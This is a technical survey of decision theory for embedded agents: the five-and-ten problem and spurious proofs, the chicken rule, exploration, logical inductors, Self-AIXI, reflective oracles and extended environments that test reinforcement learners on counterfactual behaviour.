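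3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true because the agent does not take the 10.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent has the code of both programs, so it can prove this itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The proof of Löb's theorem also relies on a quine. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P. The theorem's hypothesis then gives P. The system has therefore proved "if L is provable, then P", which is L. Since L is provable, P follows.

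Each of these steps is valid, and S is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof "spurious", since the 10 looks bad only because the agent doesn't take it. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent never sees what it would have received by taking the 10.

An agent that gives up its search early takes the 10, but nobody has worked out in general how long it must search before its choice changes. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer a statement's proof can be than the proof of "if this statement is provable, it is true". Duclaux and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify results about programs that read each other's code, but some of those results are conditional on an open question about proof length.

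The same theorem can also help an agent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. If "both cooperate" were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem it is provable and they do. In the five-and-ten problem, the same kind of reasoning leads to the worse outcome because the agent's code makes it take the 5 if it finds a proof of S.

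### Acting against proofs of one's own action

One repair is to act on the shortest proof about the two payoffs. This works in the simple problem, where it is easy to prove that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10. But Demski and Garrabrant note that spurious proofs can also be short, and that they hardly lengthen when the universe program becomes harder to analyse. If the program is rewritten in a convoluted way that leaves the payoffs unchanged, the shortest proof will be spurious. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* likewise presents a statement that provably follows from another but is not, intuitively, what would have happened if the other were true.

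A stronger remedy is the *chicken rule*. Before it does anything else, the agent searches for a proof that it will not take a particular action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. The universe's code implies that taking the 10 yields 10, and S implies that it yields 0, so both can hold only if the agent does not take the 10. If such an agent could prove S, a few more lines would therefore prove that it does not take the 10. As long as the first search covers slightly longer proofs than the second, the agent would find this longer proof and take the 10, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, S has no proof short enough for the agent to find.

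Some agents follow this rule without having it written into their code. For example, an agent might collect every proof it can find of the form "if I take this action, I get this much" and pick the action with the highest amount. If it could prove that it would never take the 5, it could also prove that taking the 5 pays a million, since anything follows from a false condition, and so it would take the 5. LessWrong's reference page *5-and-10* presents this as a way for an agent to go wrong, but adds that it depends on what the agent can deduce about itself. In a sound system, the agent cannot prove that it won't take the 5, so it cannot reach the million this way. *musings on exploration* describes the mechanism as an implicit form of exploration.

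An agent that follows the chicken rule cannot prove beforehand which action it will take, at least not with a proof that its first search would cover. In a discussion under *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), one commenter asked why an agent that knew it would take the 10 should consider anything else. Nesov replied that a prediction is just another input, and a program can respond to it in any way its author likes. If the program contradicts the prediction, the situation in which it made that prediction never actually occurs.

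Garrabrant warned in the same discussion that the rule was designed for systems that draw every consequence of what they prove. A theorem prover that doesn't might fail to prove "I take the 5" but prove "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and the second statement would complete the loop. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an adversary could also present a spurious proof to an agent that acts in accordance with proofs about itself, and so make it take an arbitrary action.

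*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post, proposes that the agent reason about altered copies of itself, one that returns 5 in this situation and one that returns 10, regardless of what the original would do. The agent then proves what payoff each copy would get. Löb's theorem does not apply because the copies do not search for proofs. A commenter objected that this is essentially causal decision theory, since it amounts to intervening on the action. The post concedes that in a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code, such an agent would defect against an opponent that cooperates only when its own cooperation is what gets the agent to cooperate.

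### Uncertainty and exploration

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs encounters the five-and-ten problem as a division by zero. To find the expected payoff of the 10 by conditioning, the agent divides by the probability that it takes the 10. If it is certain it will take the 5, the result is 0 ÷ 0. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) avoids this by assuming a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's model gives every action a probability above zero.

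This guarantees that the agent gets a number, but the number may be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that it would then be insane and much else would go wrong. It therefore rates the right-hand path as terrible, which may be the only reason it goes left.

A commenter proposed that an agent should always keep a tiny probability of each action and calculate its expected payoff as a function of p, its probability of taking the 10. Garrabrant replied with another example, in which the agent has a twin with identical code and both get nothing unless they choose alike. The agent can prove that they will match, which makes its expected payoff 5 + 5p. But if it can also prove, through Löb's theorem, that the twin takes the 5, its expected payoff is 5 − 5p. If the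 agent defaults to the 5 when its proofs conflict, the twin does too, which completes the proof that the twin takes the 5. The commenter answered that the twin would have its own tiny chance of deviating, so neither could prove that they would match.

In *epsilon-exploration*, the agent actually takes a random action with a small probability, ε, and learns from the result. After enough rounds, it has seen what taking the 10 pays. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

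In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that explores by picking at random in 1% of rounds loses only 2.5 cents a round on average. But Garrabrant notes that some actions are irreversible, such as shutting oneself off. If one of the two actions shut the agent off, an agent exploring at the same rate would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. He suggests that an agent with a source of randomness could simulate worlds in which the random draw came out differently, learn from those, and almost never explore in its own world. This works only if the environment does not also respond to what happens in the simulated worlds.

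A harder objection is that an action may have different consequences when the agent takes it at random. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its source code. An occasional random theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, so exploration would teach the agent that stealing has good results. But the interviewer would never hire an agent with a policy of stealing.

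Garrabrant makes a similar point with a coin-matching game. The agent wins if it picks the same side as Omega, who can predict the agent's probabilities but not its random draws. Omega picks heads if the agent's probability of heads is below one half, and tails otherwise. An agent that nearly always picks tails will find that heads wins every time it explores. But if it switches to heads, Omega switches to tails. The agent does best by picking each side half the time, and it can't learn this if it treats the value of heads as fixed.

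In the *Troll Bridge* problem, crossing a bridge is worthwhile, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only because it is exploring. Every crossing the agent experiences ends badly, so it never crosses on purpose, although doing so would be safe.

Exploration is also hard to justify in a decision that the agent will face only once. The information gained in a repeated problem can outweigh the loss from acting randomly, but in a single choice between $5 and $10, the random action only makes the calculation possible. The agent could instead rely on the uncertainty it has before it finishes thinking, but this requires a theory of probability for facts that the agent could in principle compute.

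### Learned beliefs about one's own outputs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats a statement's probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Traders buy and sell these shares while a theorem prover slowly releases proven statements. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit, where exploiting means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper proves that a computer can generate such prices, including prices for statements about what a program will output and about the prices themselves.

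One theorem shows that logical inductors can estimate their own probabilities. Suppose a program can quickly generate a list of statements, one for each day. If the inductor's probability for the day's statement lies comfortably between a and b, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that this probability is in that range. If the probability lies clearly outside the range, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that it is outside. The errors shrink towards zero as the days pass.

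Diagonal sentences don't rule this out, because the inductor knows its own beliefs to a high but limited precision. One such sentence is "on day n, the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 80%", which is true only if the inductor does give it a probability below 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's probability for such sentences converges to 80%. Traders buy when the price is below 80 cents and sell when it is above, until it is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The result requires traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at a threshold, there might be no stable price.

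Logical inductors also have a form of trust in their own reasoning that Löb's theorem rules out for proof systems. Roughly, if an inductor learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, it gives the statement at least 95% now. By contrast, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and proposes two weaker logics that remain consistent.

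These guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as "abysmal", and no computable bound exists on how long it takes to converge. The guarantees also don't cover logical counterfactuals. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has a proof, any statement can be derived from the assumption that it is false. Similarly, an agent that has worked out its own action can derive any consequence from the assumption that it takes a different one.

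Accurate beliefs about oneself are therefore not enough to solve the five-and-ten problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that an agent using a logical inductor may fail to settle on the 10, because nobody observes the results of untaken actions. A trader can bet that the 10 would pay badly, and the bet is never resolved as long as the agent takes the 5. A commenter noted that idealised agents do not need the chicken rule if they have a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any program will stop. This suggests that the obstacle comes from approximating such agents. *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* (Benson-Tilsen) outlines an agent that uses what earlier agents in a sequence did to learn what its own actions would lead to.

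### Thin counterfactuals

The reasoner could also explore at an early stage, when it has less information and every action still has a real chance of occurring. But by later stages it has learned that the agent will not explore, and the division by zero returns. A simplified decision problem isolates this difficulty by giving the agent an observation that reveals whether it will explore.

Suppose that a red and a blue envelope contain $10 and $5, and a fair coin decides which contains which. Usually the agent chooses for itself, but occasionally a random draw forces it to take one or the other. The agent first sees one of six symbols, which depends on both the coin and the draw:

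| | Agent chooses | Forced to take red | Forced to take blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 in red | K | M (gets $10) | P (gets $5) |
| $10 in blue | L | N (gets $5) | Q (gets $10) |

The agent also has an accurate probability distribution over symbols, actions and payoffs, including its own behaviour. Reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that use them, make this self-reference possible. The agent can tell from the distribution which column a symbol belongs to, but it does not know which symbols share a row.

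An agent that ignores its symbol can estimate the value of both envelopes by conditioning, because exploration gives each choice a positive probability. It averages $7.50, which is acceptable, but it doesn't use the information about where the $10 is. An agent that uses the symbol fully cannot do even that well reliably. If it always takes blue when it sees K, the probability of taking red given K is zero, so it cannot estimate by conditioning what red would have paid.

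A *thin counterfactual* is a guess about which symbols share a row. When the agent sees K, it uses this guess to infer the hidden state, forgets the symbol but keeps what it inferred, and then conditions on taking red. Red still has a positive probability because the random draw is independent of the coin. The agent values red at $10 if it groups K with M, but at $5 if it groups K with N, in which case it may keep taking blue.

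The agent picks the guess with the highest expected payoff, as judged before it saw any symbol. A guess that is too favourable to an action does little harm, because the agent's distribution is accurate about whatever it regularly does. This agent provably earns as much as any agent could, which is $9.975 on average with exploration in 1% of rounds. Its estimate for the action it takes is usually accurate too. If it explores once in 10,000 rounds, the error is below 4% of the maximum payoff at least 99% of the time.

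The proof assumes that the payoff depends only on the hidden state and the action, so the payoff is the same whether the agent chose the action or the random draw forced it. The security guard and Troll Bridge problems both violate this assumption. Such an agent would not choose to cross the bridge, and it would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

Troll Bridge is also a problem for other approaches. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, because otherwise someone could offer it a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. But the paper acknowledges that such agents do "silly things" at the bridge. One suggestion, not yet worked out when it was made, is for the agent to explore at every stage of its reasoning. If the troll punishes exploration at one stage, the agent could still learn from the stage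 before.

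## Universal agents that predict their own actions: Self-AIXI and its successors

The programs in the previous section had access to their own source code. An agent without that access can learn to predict its next action from its past ones, just as it learns to predict the world. Researchers have worked out when this succeeds for *universal* agents, idealised learners with unlimited computing power and almost no built-in knowledge of their surroundings.

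### AIXI and what it leaves out

The standard universal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate. Each hypothesis starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in its shortest description, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' theorem as it receives *percepts* (observations and rewards). To choose an action, it searches every possible sequence of future actions and percepts and takes the first step of the best plan. No computer can run AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent earns more reward on average across these environments with these weights, although another agent may do better in a particular one.

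AIXI predicts only its percepts. Its actions enter the calculation as free choices, which *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares to the buttons a person presses in a video game. AIXI also cannot be part of one of its own hypotheses. For each environment in its hypothesis class, a program can approximate the probabilities from below, with a series of rising estimates, but no program can do this for AIXI's choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that an environment containing a second AIXI therefore lies outside the class, so the first has no guarantee of learning to predict it.

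### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent that replaces most of AIXI's search with self-prediction. Self-AIXI keeps the mixture of environments and adds a separate mixture of policies that it might itself be following:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) π(a | h), summed over all candidate policies π

Here h is the history so far, π(a | h) is the probability that policy π takes action a after that history, and ω(π | h) is the weight of π. The mixture ζ is the agent's self-model. After each action, the agent updates the weights:

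ω(π | ha) = ω(π | h) × π(a | h) ÷ ζ(a | h)

This is Bayes' theorem again, with the agent's own action as the evidence. Suppose there are only two candidates, "always left" and "fair coin", with equal weights, and the agent goes left three times. "Always left" gave those actions a probability of 1, and "fair coin" gave them ⅛. The new weight of "always left" and the prediction for the next action are

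ω(always left) = (½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅛) = 8/9

ζ(left) = 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × ½ = 17/18 ≈ 94%

A single move to the right would reduce the weight of "always left" to zero for good.

For each action, Self-AIXI calculates the discounted reward it would expect if it took that action now and then behaved as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest value. It optimises only the current action, whereas the tiger planner in the first section assumed that its later choices would also be the best available.

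Suppose that after the three lefts, the agent will earn a reward of 1 if it goes left twice more. Ignoring discounting, AIXI values going left at 1, because it plans to go left again. Self-AIXI values going left at the probability that it will go left again. Catt and colleagues' formula puts this at 94%, using the weights from before the action under consideration. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) treats that as a mistake. In its version, the agent takes its current action as evidence about its later ones. It first updates the weights as if it had already gone left a fourth time, which gives 33/34, or 97%. If it considers going right, it expects to go left afterwards only half the time.

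Self-AIXI's choices improve because each one is at least as good as the behaviour its self-model predicted. The choice then becomes part of the history, the self-model learns to predict choices of that quality, and the next choice improves on those. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero learn similarly, by training a network to predict what a search will choose. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the effect for an agent that searches k steps ahead. Once its self-model has learned to predict the results, the same search in effect looks 2k steps ahead, and so on.

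### When Self-AIXI catches up with AIXI

Catt and colleagues proved that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI's policy and AIXI's shrinks to zero as Self-AIXI gains experience. The proof requires that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and that its candidate policies include its own policy. The policy must also be "sensible off-policy", a condition on what would happen after actions the agent doesn't take.

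The proof starts from the fact that an agent with an accurate self-model has little to gain by changing only its current action, because it already picks the best one. Suppose it could gain less than β this way. Its total shortfall, compared with the best possible policy, is then less than

β ÷ (1 − γ(1 + α))

where γ is the discount factor. The number α limits how much larger the expected shortfall could be after the worst available action than after the action the agent takes. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 10β if α is 0 and 100β if α is 0.1. If α is above about 0.11, there is no bound at all.

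Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives an example in which the off-policy condition fails. An agent on an island wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent's self-model gives swimming a probability of only 40%, jumping in is worth 0.4, so the agent stays. Once in the water it would swim, because swimming is then the better action, but it never finds this out. AIXI would jump, because it plans both steps together. Wyeth objects that the off-policy condition comes close to assuming what Catt and colleagues set out to prove, since it amounts to the agent knowing in advance that it would swim.

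Catt and colleagues also tested computable approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI on five small tasks. Both agents ran 500 simulations of the future before each action. The AIXI approximation chose its later moves in these simulations at random, while the Self-AIXI approximation used a learned prediction of its own moves. On a tiger problem, the average reward per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps was −0.29 with random moves and 0.5 with self-prediction. Self-prediction also did better in a maze and a grid world, but made no significant difference in two simple games. Each task was run only once. The results are also weak evidence that self-prediction can replace planning, because both agents searched, and random moves are a poor substitute for the later choices of a full planner.

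### The grain-of-truth problem

A Bayesian learner can count on finding the truth only if it gave the truth some weight at the start. If the agent with the candidates "always left" and "fair coin" actually alternates between left and right, its first move to the right eliminates "always left". From then on it predicts left with 50% probability, although its behaviour is regular.

Adding the missing policy to the list is not enough, because the agent's policy depends on the list. A new candidate changes the self-model and therefore the values of the actions, so the agent may then follow a policy that is not on the new list either. The class of candidates must already contain the policy of an agent that reasons about the whole class. Game theorists call this the *grain-of-truth problem*, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993 for players who try to learn one another's strategies. Catt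 and colleagues assumed that a suitable class exists for Self-AIXI but did not construct one.

Small solutions are easy to find. Wyeth and colleagues describe one for two players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round or until someone defects, and defects from then on. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, and that strategy is also in the class. But this class works only for a single game that both players know. The class of all strategies is too large, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each a positive weight.

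### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced the *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that makes much larger solutions possible. A program can query the oracle about the behaviour of any program, including programs that query the same oracle. Each query consists of a randomised program, an input and a number p. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with a probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

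The oracle avoids contradictions by giving random answers where necessary. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would never output 1. If it were below one half, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, and the oracle must answer yes half the time. The diagonal argument in the previous section rules out a correct prediction of such a program's action, but not a correct probability. If the query used 80% instead, the program would output 1 exactly 80% of the time, which matches the probability that a logical inductor approaches for the corresponding sentence.

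A program can narrow down any such probability by querying the oracle about one half, then a quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten queries leave an interval less than 0.001 wide. A program can therefore predict itself without running a copy of itself, which avoids the endless chain of simulations. The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle answers as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5.

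Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the oracle's true probability of answering yes. A real machine could run this program and stop at any time, but we would not know how far off its current guess was. This is still an advantage over AIXI, whose exact choices are not limit-computable.

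If AIXI's hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, the agent's own policy can also be such a program. This *reflective AIXI* can therefore give positive weight to worlds that contain other agents like itself. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these programs to study agents that do not know what game they are playing. Each agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. If all the agents do this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain much by changing only its own strategy.

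Wyeth and colleagues extended this to ordinary Bayesian players who know the game. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time, although their decision rule does not require them to randomise. They do so because the oracle's answers can make the two options exactly equal in value. Earlier impossibility results do not apply, partly because they assume that rewards can vary by arbitrary small amounts, which would break such ties.

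These results require all the agents to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents, but it is more natural for a single agent that predicts itself.

### Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle

Wyeth and colleagues used the reflective oracle to fill the gap in the theory of Self-AIXI. They proved that if the candidate policies are all those that a program with the oracle can compute, Self-AIXI's own policy is among them, provided that it can break ties at random. One of their theorems assumes an environment model that an ordinary program can evaluate to any desired precision. Another allows the environment model to use the oracle too, so the environment can contain other agents of the same kind.

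They did not deal with the off-policy condition, and noted that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed the need for it by proving that a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes takes a random action eventually comes close to the best possible performance. Random actions let the agent discover the value of options it would otherwise avoid. But the result compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation onwards. An agent whose exploration has permanently reduced the reward available to it can still meet this standard, because by then even the best policy can obtain little reward.

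Kim and Lee also describe AIQI, an agent that models neither its environment nor its own policy. It uses its history to predict the total reward that will follow each action, and it usually takes the action with the highest predicted total. The rewards in its history depended partly on its later actions, so its predictions take its later behaviour into account. It too needs a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can supply. AIQI shows that an agent can learn the consequences of its own policy without modelling that policy. Catt and colleagues count Self-AIXI's separate self-model as a safety advantage because people could analyse it on its own, but AIQI has no self-model to analyse.

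### Actions as evidence about the world

Self-AIXI has a self-model, but keeps it apart from its model of the environment. Its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that combine the two. Their hypotheses are whole *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The update after an action has the same form as Self-AIXI's:

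w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) ÷ ρ(a | h)

Here λ is a universe, w is its weight and ρ is the mixture of all the universes. Because λ also describes the agent's surroundings, the agent's action can be evidence about them.

This matters most when the surroundings contain similar agents. Suppose that two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 4 and the other gets nothing. The agent is fairly confident, but not certain, that the other player will make the same move:

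| Universe | Weight before acting | Weight after cooperating | Weight after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 45% | 90% | 0 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 5% | 10% | 0 |
| Only the other cooperates | 5% | 0 | 10% |
| Both defect | 45% | 0 | 90% |

Cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, so the agent cooperates. If Self-AIXI starts with a 50% probability that the other player will cooperate and regards that player's move as independent of its own, it values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 2.5, so it defects.

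A prior that favours short descriptions can put high weight on matching moves without the designer specifying it. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so such a prior gives more weight to universes where the agents are similar.

Agents that reason this way follow evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist would object that the other player's move does not depend on the agent's, and that defecting earns 1 more either way. Combining the two models also does not make the agent updateless, so it would still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

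The difference from Self-AIXI is smaller than the example suggests. Wyeth shows that when both agents use reflective oracles, each assigns every possible history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns it. The two agents therefore start with different assumptions but can learn the same things. Self-AIXI's hypotheses include an environment in which the other player always matches its move. Over many games against its copy, it could learn this rule if it tried both moves, and then cooperate. In a single game it has no chance to learn, so its choice depends on its prior.

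A joint predictor also needs a grain of truth, but the true universe depends on its prior, because a different prior would lead the agent to act differently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves this problem both with reflective oracles and with a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, which is a predictor that the programs among its hypotheses can query.

### When a joint predictor fails to learn

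Without such a device, predicting actions and percepts together can make an agent worse at learning about its environment. Wyeth and Hutter studied *joint AIXI*, which applies the ordinary universal predictor to the combined sequence. They considered an environment in which each percept repeats the agent's last action. AIXI learns this quickly, because it takes the actions as given and the correct hypothesis never makes an error. But for some action sequences, the joint predictor never settles on the rule and repeatedly gives the correct percept a probability clearly below 1. Its hypotheses have to predict the actions as well, so a hypothesis with the right percept rule can lose weight by predicting the actions badly.

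No program can generate such a sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, and they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. The universal predictor normally reserves some probability for the sequence ending. Wyeth and Hutter found a partial remedy, which is to rescale its predictions for the next symbol so that they add up to one. The predictor then learns every deterministic environment, but they left open whether rescaling also works for environments with randomness.

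*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a universal predictor with a reflective oracle does not have this weakness. The proof compares the predictor with a hybrid hypothesis that uses the correct rule wherever the rule applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The oracle makes those forecasts computable, so the hybrid is among the predictor's hypotheses and has a positive weight. The predictor can predict worse than the hybrid only where the rule applies, and the hybrid's initial weight limits how much worse it can do in total.

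If the hybrid takes 20 bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, the predictor can give the correct percept a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, however long the sequence is. This holds for every sequence of actions, even one an adversary chooses. Kusum also covers probabilistic rules, such as one that gives a percept a probability between 60% and 70%. The predictor's forecasts then converge to that range with probability 1.

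### Self-trust

Wyeth combines a joint predictor, a reflective oracle and one-step planning in an agent called *self-reflective AIXI*. One reason for planning only one step ahead is that an agent may not control all its later actions. For example, radiation in some rooms of a nuclear site might flip bits in a cleaning robot's memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering these rooms, each time planning to behave properly once inside. It cannot learn that it will misbehave, because it plans its actions and never predicts them. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from experience what it tends to do in such rooms and stay out of them.

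The same openness about its own behaviour leaves the agent on the first island in the swimming example. Wyeth therefore looked for an assumption under which the agent would act almost as well as a full planner, and proposed *self-trust*, which means that the agent gives a weight close to 1 to the hypothesis that it is in the true environment and will keep choosing actions by its own decision rule. If this were sufficient, the agent would only have to assume that it would keep to its policy, not that the policy was good.

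Wyeth published a proof for environments without randomness, but later marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take. For example, an agent might be 99.9% sure of the hypothesis that it follows its own policy, which is to stay on the island. Under that hypothesis, jumping has a probability of zero. To estimate the value of jumping, the agent conditions on having jumped. This eliminates the hypothesis and leaves only those that shared the other 0.1%, which may well predict that the agent sinks.

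This is another form of the difficulty in the five-and-ten problem. Wyeth suggests that a "cooperative" reflective oracle might repair the proof, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

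## Reinforcement learners tested on what they would have done

Reinforcement learners (programs that learn from rewards by trial and error) run on ordinary computers, unlike universal agents, so researchers can test whether they take their own hypothetical behaviour into account. One test bases a learner's rewards on what its policy would output for inputs it never receives.

### Environments that run the agent

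*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2022) calls such tests *extended environments*. An ordinary environment computes the next observation and reward from the history of observations, rewards and actions. An extended environment also takes the agent as an input, so it can run a copy of the agent on a made-up history and base the next observation and reward on what the copy does.

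The opening example is an obstacle course. On an ordinary course, spikes might appear when the agent steps on a button, and the agent can discover this by stepping on it. On an extended course there is no button, but spikes appear if the agent would have stepped on a button had there been one. An agent that considers only what has happened will be unable to predict these spikes. Rewinding an ordinary course and adding a button would not be the same test, because the agent would remember its first attempt.

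In one of the environments that Alexander and colleagues built, "Tempting Button", the agent moves through a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. If there is a button, the agent earns 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. If there is no button, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment runs a copy of the agent on the same history with a button added, and pays −1 if the copy pushes it and 1 if it doesn't. An agent that pushes a fraction p of buttons therefore earns an average of

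0.25 × (2p − 1) + 0.75 × (1 − 2p) = 0.5 − p

per room. Pushing every button yields −0.5 and pushing none yields +0.5, although each push is free money when the agent makes it. As in counterfactual mugging, the better policy gives up a sure gain in one situation for the sake of others.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learners for 100,000 steps each, with five repetitions. Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation, and DQN replaces the table with a neural network. A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The last column below gives the share of buttons pushed, calculated from each score with the formula, assuming the copy pushes as often as the agent.

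| Learner | Average reward per room | Implied share of buttons pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | Over 99% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that decides by coin toss whether to push each button, which would earn 0. Their update rules give them no signal to push less. In a room with a button, pushing earns 2 more than not pushing, so the learner pushes more often. In a room without one, every action earns the same, so the update doesn't favor any of them. Rewards in the empty rooms fall as the learner pushes more buttons, but the update doesn't connect that fall to the pushing. PPO's higher score is not evidence of self-reflection, since a learner that was slower to start pushing would get the same result.

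### A measure of self-reflection

Alexander and colleagues define an agent's self-reflection as its weighted total score over extended environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all well-behaved extended environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it receives in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. An environment is well-behaved if a computer can run it and every computable agent's total reward lies between −1 and 1. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the same formula in 2007 as a measure of intelligence, but they included only ordinary environments.

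Two agents that always behave the same way can score the same on one measure and differently on the other. Suppose one agent takes action A whatever happens. Another does the same, except that it would take B if its history showed that it had just taken B. Neither ever takes B, so they earn the same reward in every ordinary environment. But an extended environment can run each agent on a history in which it has just taken B, and pay 1 only if the agent would then take A. Only the first agent earns this reward, so a high score can depend on what an agent would do after an action it would never take.

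No program can compute K, so the formula cannot produce a score. In an earlier, 2021 version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues took a plain average over 25 environments they chose because they found them interesting. One rewards the agent for acting as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. Another rewards it for acting as it would have if its history had happened in reverse order. A third shows it statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1" and rewards it for judging them correctly.

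Some of these environments take much more computation to run than others. An environment that tests what the agent would do if its past rewards had been zero can train a single copy alongside the agent. If the environment reverses the agent's history instead, each new experience becomes the first entry. A learner's behaviour may depend on the order of its experiences, so the environment has to train a new copy from the beginning at every step. Over 100,000 steps, this takes about 5 billion training updates instead of 100,000. The copy must also use the same random numbers as the agent, or its choices may differ from those the agent would have made.

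### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues also describe a way to modify an agent, which they call the *reality check*. Before acting, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken each action in its history. If so, it acts as the original agent would. If not, it treats the situation as unreal and repeats its first action from then on. Since a real history contains only actions the agent did take, the check never changes its behaviour outside a simulation.

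The researchers tested the modification on DQN and PPO. Because very simple agents can do well in very simple environments by luck, they combined the extended environments with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent in effect has several joysticks, identical except for colour. Any of them moves the cart, but the agent is penalised for using the wrong colour. In one version, the right colour was the one the agent would have chosen if all its past rewards had been zero. In the other, it was the one the agent would have chosen with half its learning rate, which controls how far each experience changes its behaviour.

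Each learner played 10,000 episodes with and without the reality check, and Alexander and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times. They report the scores as learning curves. With the reality check, both DQN and PPO scored significantly higher in both environments.

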